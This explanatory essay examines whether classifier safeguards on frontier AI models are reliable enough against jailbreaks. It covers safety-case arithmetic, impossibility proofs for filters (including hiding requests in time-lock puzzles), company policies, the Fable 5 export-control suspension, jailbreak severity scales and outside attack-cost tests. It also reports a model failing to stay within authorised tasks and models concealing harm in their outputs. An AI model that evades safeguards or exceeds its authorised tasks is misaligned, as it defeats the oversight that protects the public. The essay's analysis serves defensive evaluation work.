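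Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model needs 100 answers and 50 days to have a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the same chance takes 80 days. If 20% of attackers would persist for 50 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards cut the risk from this group by three-quarters, entirely because more attackers give up.

The developer also has to plan for safeguards getting worse after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. In the example, it keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still needed time to use the answers, so a one-month response was fast enough.

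The estimate depends most on the assumption that the attack takes at least two weeks and needs a steady supply of answers. Both the delay and the one-month response require it. If the attacker in the illustration is stuck on a single question, the safeguards add only the time needed to get one answer. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, participants spent about 30 hours, or roughly four working days, for each person who got an answer. If the share of attackers who persist falls by the same proportion each day, from 20% at 50 days to 5% at 80, about 17% would persist for 54 days. The safeguards would then cut the risk by about a sixth instead of three-quarters.

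Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a safety case is "difficult to justify" when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open how to handle threats that develop faster than a developer can respond. Their paper is the most complete published example of how to argue that a classifier safeguard is good enough, but it doesn't cover threats that require only a few requests.

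The argument also depends on the red team being more skilled on average than the novices it represents. That assumption was reasonable when finding a jailbreak took an expert many hours. It is weaker if an expert publishes a method that a novice can copy, or if a novice can use an automated tool like the one AISI announced in 2026. To allow for this, testers in the example can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. This doesn't cover methods that attackers share privately.

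The red team measures E(r), but experts have to estimate most of the other inputs, including how many people will try, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Righetti's wide ranges show how uncertain such estimates can be. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They expect an uncertain model to be more useful than none, but warn that very cautious inputs could lead developers to restrict AI models unnecessarily.

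### Proofs that a perfect filter is impossible

Testing can support only a limited claim about the attacks that testers tried. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every attack, but the main proofs so far show that perfect filters are impossible under certain conditions.

The main result of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is based on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and using more computers in parallel doesn't speed it up. In the classic version, the solver must square a number repeatedly, while the creator knows a secret that provides a shortcut.

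The researchers consider a dangerous request hidden in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. A powerful model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or even detect that the prompt contains one. The researchers prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that an attacker can misuse in this way without a fast filter detecting it.

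The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible but nobody has proved. It also requires a filter that is significantly faster than the model. Real classifiers usually meet this condition, since developers want them to add little to the cost of running the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because the developer could use the filter as its model and would then have to make the filter safe. The filter also has to accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything.

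The least realistic part of the proof is its model, which Ball and colleagues designed to look for hidden requests, solve the puzzles and obey what it finds. The theorem establishes that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT behaves this way or that an attacker could make either do so. The researchers acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

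An output filter has an advantage here because it can check the dangerous answer even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters, which holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. But it relies on answers whose harm no efficient filter can recognise and only the eventual consequences reveal. Their example is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The result fits an untrustworthy model that conceals harm in its work better than it fits a person who wants readable instructions for a weapon. Such instructions are dangerous because a human can understand them, and a classifier can often recognise them for the same reason. This isn't guaranteed, because an attacker could ask for the answer in disguised form.

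Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that a safeguard needs access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic's newest classifier includes a linear probe that reads the model's internal activations, so the paper's main theorem doesn't directly cover it. This doesn't show that the probe works, because it could still miss harmful requests for other reasons.

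Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a related conclusion without cryptography. They consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, and prove that it can't have all of these properties:

- Continuity: it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- Utility preservation: it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: the model's output is safe for every prompt.

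They also assume that the space of prompts is connected, so that small changes can lead gradually from a safe prompt to a dangerous one. For example, the prompts could be points on a line from 0 to 1, where each point's position is its danger score and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts alike, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too, so it lets through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

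This basic result concerns only prompts exactly on the boundary. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the failure doesn't matter if the model's behaviour there is harmless. A further theorem shows that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if the danger score rises faster near the boundary than the defence can reduce it. The researchers checked the whole theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions describe real safeguards.

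An ordinary classifier safeguard does not satisfy these conditions. With a threshold of 0.5, it allows a prompt scoring 0.499 and blocks a nearly identical one scoring 0.501. Bhatt and colleagues use nearly the same example to show that a defence can be complete if it doesn't have to be continuous. They explicitly exclude classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision, output filters and systems that may reject prompts.

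The paper's experiment shows how much the exclusion matters. It mapped how an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, responded to 82 kinds of prompt, of which 66 led to unsafe output. A defence that could make only small changes to a prompt left 55 of those unsafe, while one that could make larger changes, breaking the continuity condition, left none. The theorem therefore gives no reason to rule out a real classifier that catches everything. The experiment doesn't show that one would, because the map had only two dimensions and the defence worked by replacing dangerous prompts with quite different ones.

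### Whether an imperfect filter can be good enough

Neither proof rules out a safeguard that fails rarely. The worked example permits a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and a proof that the rate can't be exactly zero doesn't exclude that. Both proofs also depend on the filter letting harmless prompts through, but a developer can choose to block many of them, as Anthropic did with biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

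A safety margin, which refuses some harmless requests, works well against the failures that Bhatt and colleagues describe. Those failures lie on or near the boundary between safe and dangerous prompts, and the margin blocks that region. In the example with the line, blocking everything above 0.4 means refusing some harmless requests, but it leaves no boundary prompt to exploit if the danger scores are accurate.

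Making the filter stricter helps much less against the attack that Ball and colleagues describe. If a filter can't distinguish the hidden requests from innocent prompts, it has to accept both at almost the same rate. A filter that accepts 90% of the innocent prompts will also accept about 90% of the dangerous ones. To reduce the miss rate to 1 in 10,000, it would have to refuse 9,999 of every 10,000 innocent prompts of that kind. Blocking biology questions wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous prompt could look like a request for a recipe. The developer would have to rely on checking the answer, reading the model's activations, or making sure that its model doesn't follow hidden requests.

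For a few-shot threat, whether an imperfect filter is adequate depends on how hard its gaps are to find, which the impossibility proofs do not address. The 3/n rule gives an idea of what it would take to show that they are hard enough to find. In the worked example, each of the ten attackers can have at most a 1% chance of getting an answer. If each spends 100 hours trying, and every hour is equally likely to succeed, finding a way through has to take at least 10,000 hours on average. That is over 300 times the 30 hours per successful person in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, though classifiers have improved since then. To support the figure with 95% confidence, testers as skilled as the attackers would have to work for 30,000 hours without getting a single dangerous answer. (The attackers and their hours are illustrative.)

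That is about 15 years of full-time work for one person, or a few months for a team of 50. A large AI company could afford it, but it is about 17 times as much testing as Anthropic reported for its final system, and that testing counted a jailbreak only if it answered most of the questions. If the attackers share what they find, one success gives all ten the answer, and the developer needs about 300,000 hours of testing in which nobody gets an answer. The developer also has to leave the safeguard unchanged throughout. If the testers get an answer after 20,000 hours, fixing the weakness creates a new version, and the developer has to start counting again.

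## The standards developers and governments have applied

No developer has reported anything near 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous answer, and no government has required that much. Developers' policies instead describe an adequate safeguard in words, and the developer usually decides whether its own safeguard meets that description.

### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs at each level of danger. In the 2025 version, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applied once a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 safeguards had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

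In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic rejected two strict readings of "robust". One would require safeguards to cover every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other would require them to stop the identified threats 100% of the time. Anthropic rejected both partly because its policy also requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would make little sense if the defences could never fail. It based its own reading on the situation when it wrote the standard, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and took the goal to be ending that easy access.

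In arguing that Claude Opus 4 met the standard, Anthropic assumed that an attacker needs weeks of guidance. The attacker would most likely get it by finding a universal jailbreak through an internet search. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be rare because they were hard to produce. The four people who answered all eight questions in its public challenge had needed about 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. Their answers also contained less detail than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic expected to notice and fix any jailbreak that became public.

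It then judged each of six other routes unlikely, including discovering a jailbreak privately, stealing the model and exploiting a trusted user's exemption. To buy a jailbreak on the black market, for example, an attacker would need a seller who had found it well before the bounty participants did and had not sold it to anyone who would report it.

Anthropic also ran automated tests, in which the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of successful attacks collected during an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. The 0.3% miss rate in the first test would be low enough in the worked example if each of the ten attackers tried once, but about 30 times too high if each tried 100 times. The 10,000 attempts also amount to far fewer than 10,000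 independent trials, because they reuse the same questions and techniques.

This argument is reasonable for threats that require long guidance, but weak for few-shot threats. The policy's criterion for red-teaming is that realistic attackers should be highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" dangerous information, so a safeguard could pass while occasionally leaking an answer.

The standard is also relative. Anthropic concluded that universal jailbreaks had become significantly harder to obtain. That would be equally true with ten attackers or ten thousand, but the risk would be very different.

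### What the current frameworks require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes their common structure. The developer chooses the risks to watch, sets a capability threshold for each, tests whether its model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. The thresholds don't specify how often those safeguards may fail.

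OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description of the danger is fairly precise, but the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is much less so.

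OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin's August article, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now uses safety cases and reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and who can use it. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

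Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a company governance body accepts a safety case for it. The company decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's current policy, the third version, dates from February 2026 and relies on regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Zvi also notes that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's latest risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

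One of the goals came close to a measurable standard for classifiers. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all of its bounty participants combined. In its October 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal with an automated system, which it had compared with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This gives Anthropic a better test, but the goal doesn't specify how few jailbreaks the test should find.

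None of the three frameworks states a permitted miss rate. To derive one, a company would have to commit to a tolerable yearly risk, and the industry has not agreed on how to choose it. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers listed acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions they were still working on, and said the answer needed public discussion. Without a stated rate, outsiders can criticise a company's judgement but can hardly show that it has broken its own rule.

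### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government judged a classifier safeguard for itself. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

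On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen staff (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

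Anthropic and the administration described the problem very differently. Anthropic at first called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of it. The administration cited a report from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, a detail missing from Anthropic's timeline. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

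By the end of the month, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's evidence and tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Kimi's result matters most because it is an open model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor and considered the government's response disproportionate, but acknowledged that it had "very limited knowledge of the specifics".

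Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI considered them "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more reserved in a letter of 26 June, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in which he wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. That day the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

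The 99% figure shows that Anthropic can close a particular gap quickly, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles techniques that nobody has reported. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests, but even that may be enough for a few-shot threat.

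If CAISI rated the old safeguards as highly as Anthropic reports, the government shut down a model that its own testers considered well protected. It had no published rule for how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic believes full robustness is probably impossible, so it tries to make sure that it and its partners find the major jailbreaks first. CNAS also considers every model vulnerable in principle, because a classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples and someone can always look for places where the boundary is wrong. If they are right, a rule that treats any bypass as a failure would keep every capable model off the market.

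### Grading a bypass by its consequences

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and a description of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The company sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a client's system to test it, until it can better confirm who is asking. It allows many low-risk requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin. The classifiers should allow the fourth category, benign work such as fixing known flaws.

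A bypass that reaches only the safety margin is therefore much less serious than one that produces ransomware. The draft scale grades each bypass on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
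- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop grading and assign the bypass level 0, "informational". Otherwise, they add up the four scores and convert the total into a level, with 4 being the most critical. They can raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If, for example, "several" means five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak. A developer that fixed 100 jailbreaks at level 1 and missed one at level 4 would then have fixed 99% of the jailbreaks but removed less than half of the total danger.

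In terms of the risk formula, a pass-or-fail rule measures only whether an answer gets through. The severity scale also includes *h*, the chance that the answer leads to catastrophe, and how many attackers could use the method, so it is a better guide to which flaw to fix first. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because the draft doesn't limit how many jailbreaks of each severity level a model may have when it goes on sale.

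Adding the scores also tends to rank broad jailbreaks above narrow ones. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability could bring down a power grid. The scale therefore depends on reviewers choosing to raise the level for few-shot threats.

A jailbreak's grade also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic instead counted harm relative to the tools people had in 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a leaked answer remains a failure even after every competitor leaks it too, whereas it would stop counting under a moving baseline.

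Severity ratings for jailbreaks are useful only if people trust whoever assigns them. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argued that developers dispute the severity of what outside researchers report and set their own timelines for fixing it. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them and judge their severity. Developers would still supply information but would no longer rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own products.

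In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed an industry-wide Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework scores four components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The table compares the three proposals.

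| What reviewers assess | Anthropic, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 | CNAS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Not scored |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
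| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Depth |

The Forum gives capability gain the most influence, using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. That should help with rating narrow but dangerous jailbreaks, whose severity a simple sum of scores can understate. The framework is a draft open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Like Anthropic's scale, it covers hacking, so developers still have no shared scale for jailbreaks in biology, where a single answer might do the most damage.

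### Comparing safeguards from outside

A severity scale grades one jailbreak at a time, so outside testers compare whole safeguards by measuring how much it costs to break them or how often attacks succeed. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to pay for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

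Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the result was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair criticism of any single score. But nearly any attacker could afford $300, including the novice with less than $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A model that holds out in one test can also be jailbroken later. By August, according to AI Frontiers, researchers had found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

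FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that at least one leading developer already uses. Companies therefore can't easily dismiss it as impractical, and a regulator could check compliance without estimating the number of attackers. But it would only bring developers with weaker safeguards up to the level of those with stronger ones, and even the best current practice may not be enough for a few-shot threat.

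The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attack attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

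In the worked example, each attacker may have at most a 1% chance of getting an answer over all attempts, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% rate for a single attempt is slightly too high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer that counts as a break in the test may not be enough to build a weapon. However, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

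### Withholding the capability

A developer that doubts its classifier can instead limit access to the capability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. OpenAI restricted the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Restricting access can greatly reduce risk without a very accurate filter. If 99 of every 100 would-be attackers never get access to the model (again an illustrative number), the risk falls by the factor of 100 that the worked example requires, even if the model answers every question. This assumes the developer keeps control of access, which Anthropic failed to do when contractors got into Mythos Preview.

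However, neither company has withheld the capability completely. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, the public can already send requests to a system with Mythos-level hacking skills, and safeguards have to stop the system from using those skills. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could undo much of the benefit of keeping Mythos 5 private. The same is true of the public version of Astra if it retains the skills it refuses to use. To avoid depending on these safeguards, a developer has to withhold the model from the public or remove the dangerous skill from it.

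OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, so the decision seems to have concerned the model's own behaviour more than misuse by customers.

Withholding a model denies people who protect hospitals or small companies a tool that could find flaws in their software before criminals do. The protection also lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

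Amodei gave that estimate in an essay of 30 November 2026, where he announced that Anthropic would delay its next model to improve its safety and security. News reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next one, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

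In September, OpenAI called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Under existing rules, companies decide how reliable their safeguards must be. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to define which risks they accept.

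Amodei's proposal would go further by having government agencies or licensed testers examine each new frontier model and letting regulators block its release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Regulators would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which for a few-shot threat means deciding how often a safeguard may fail.
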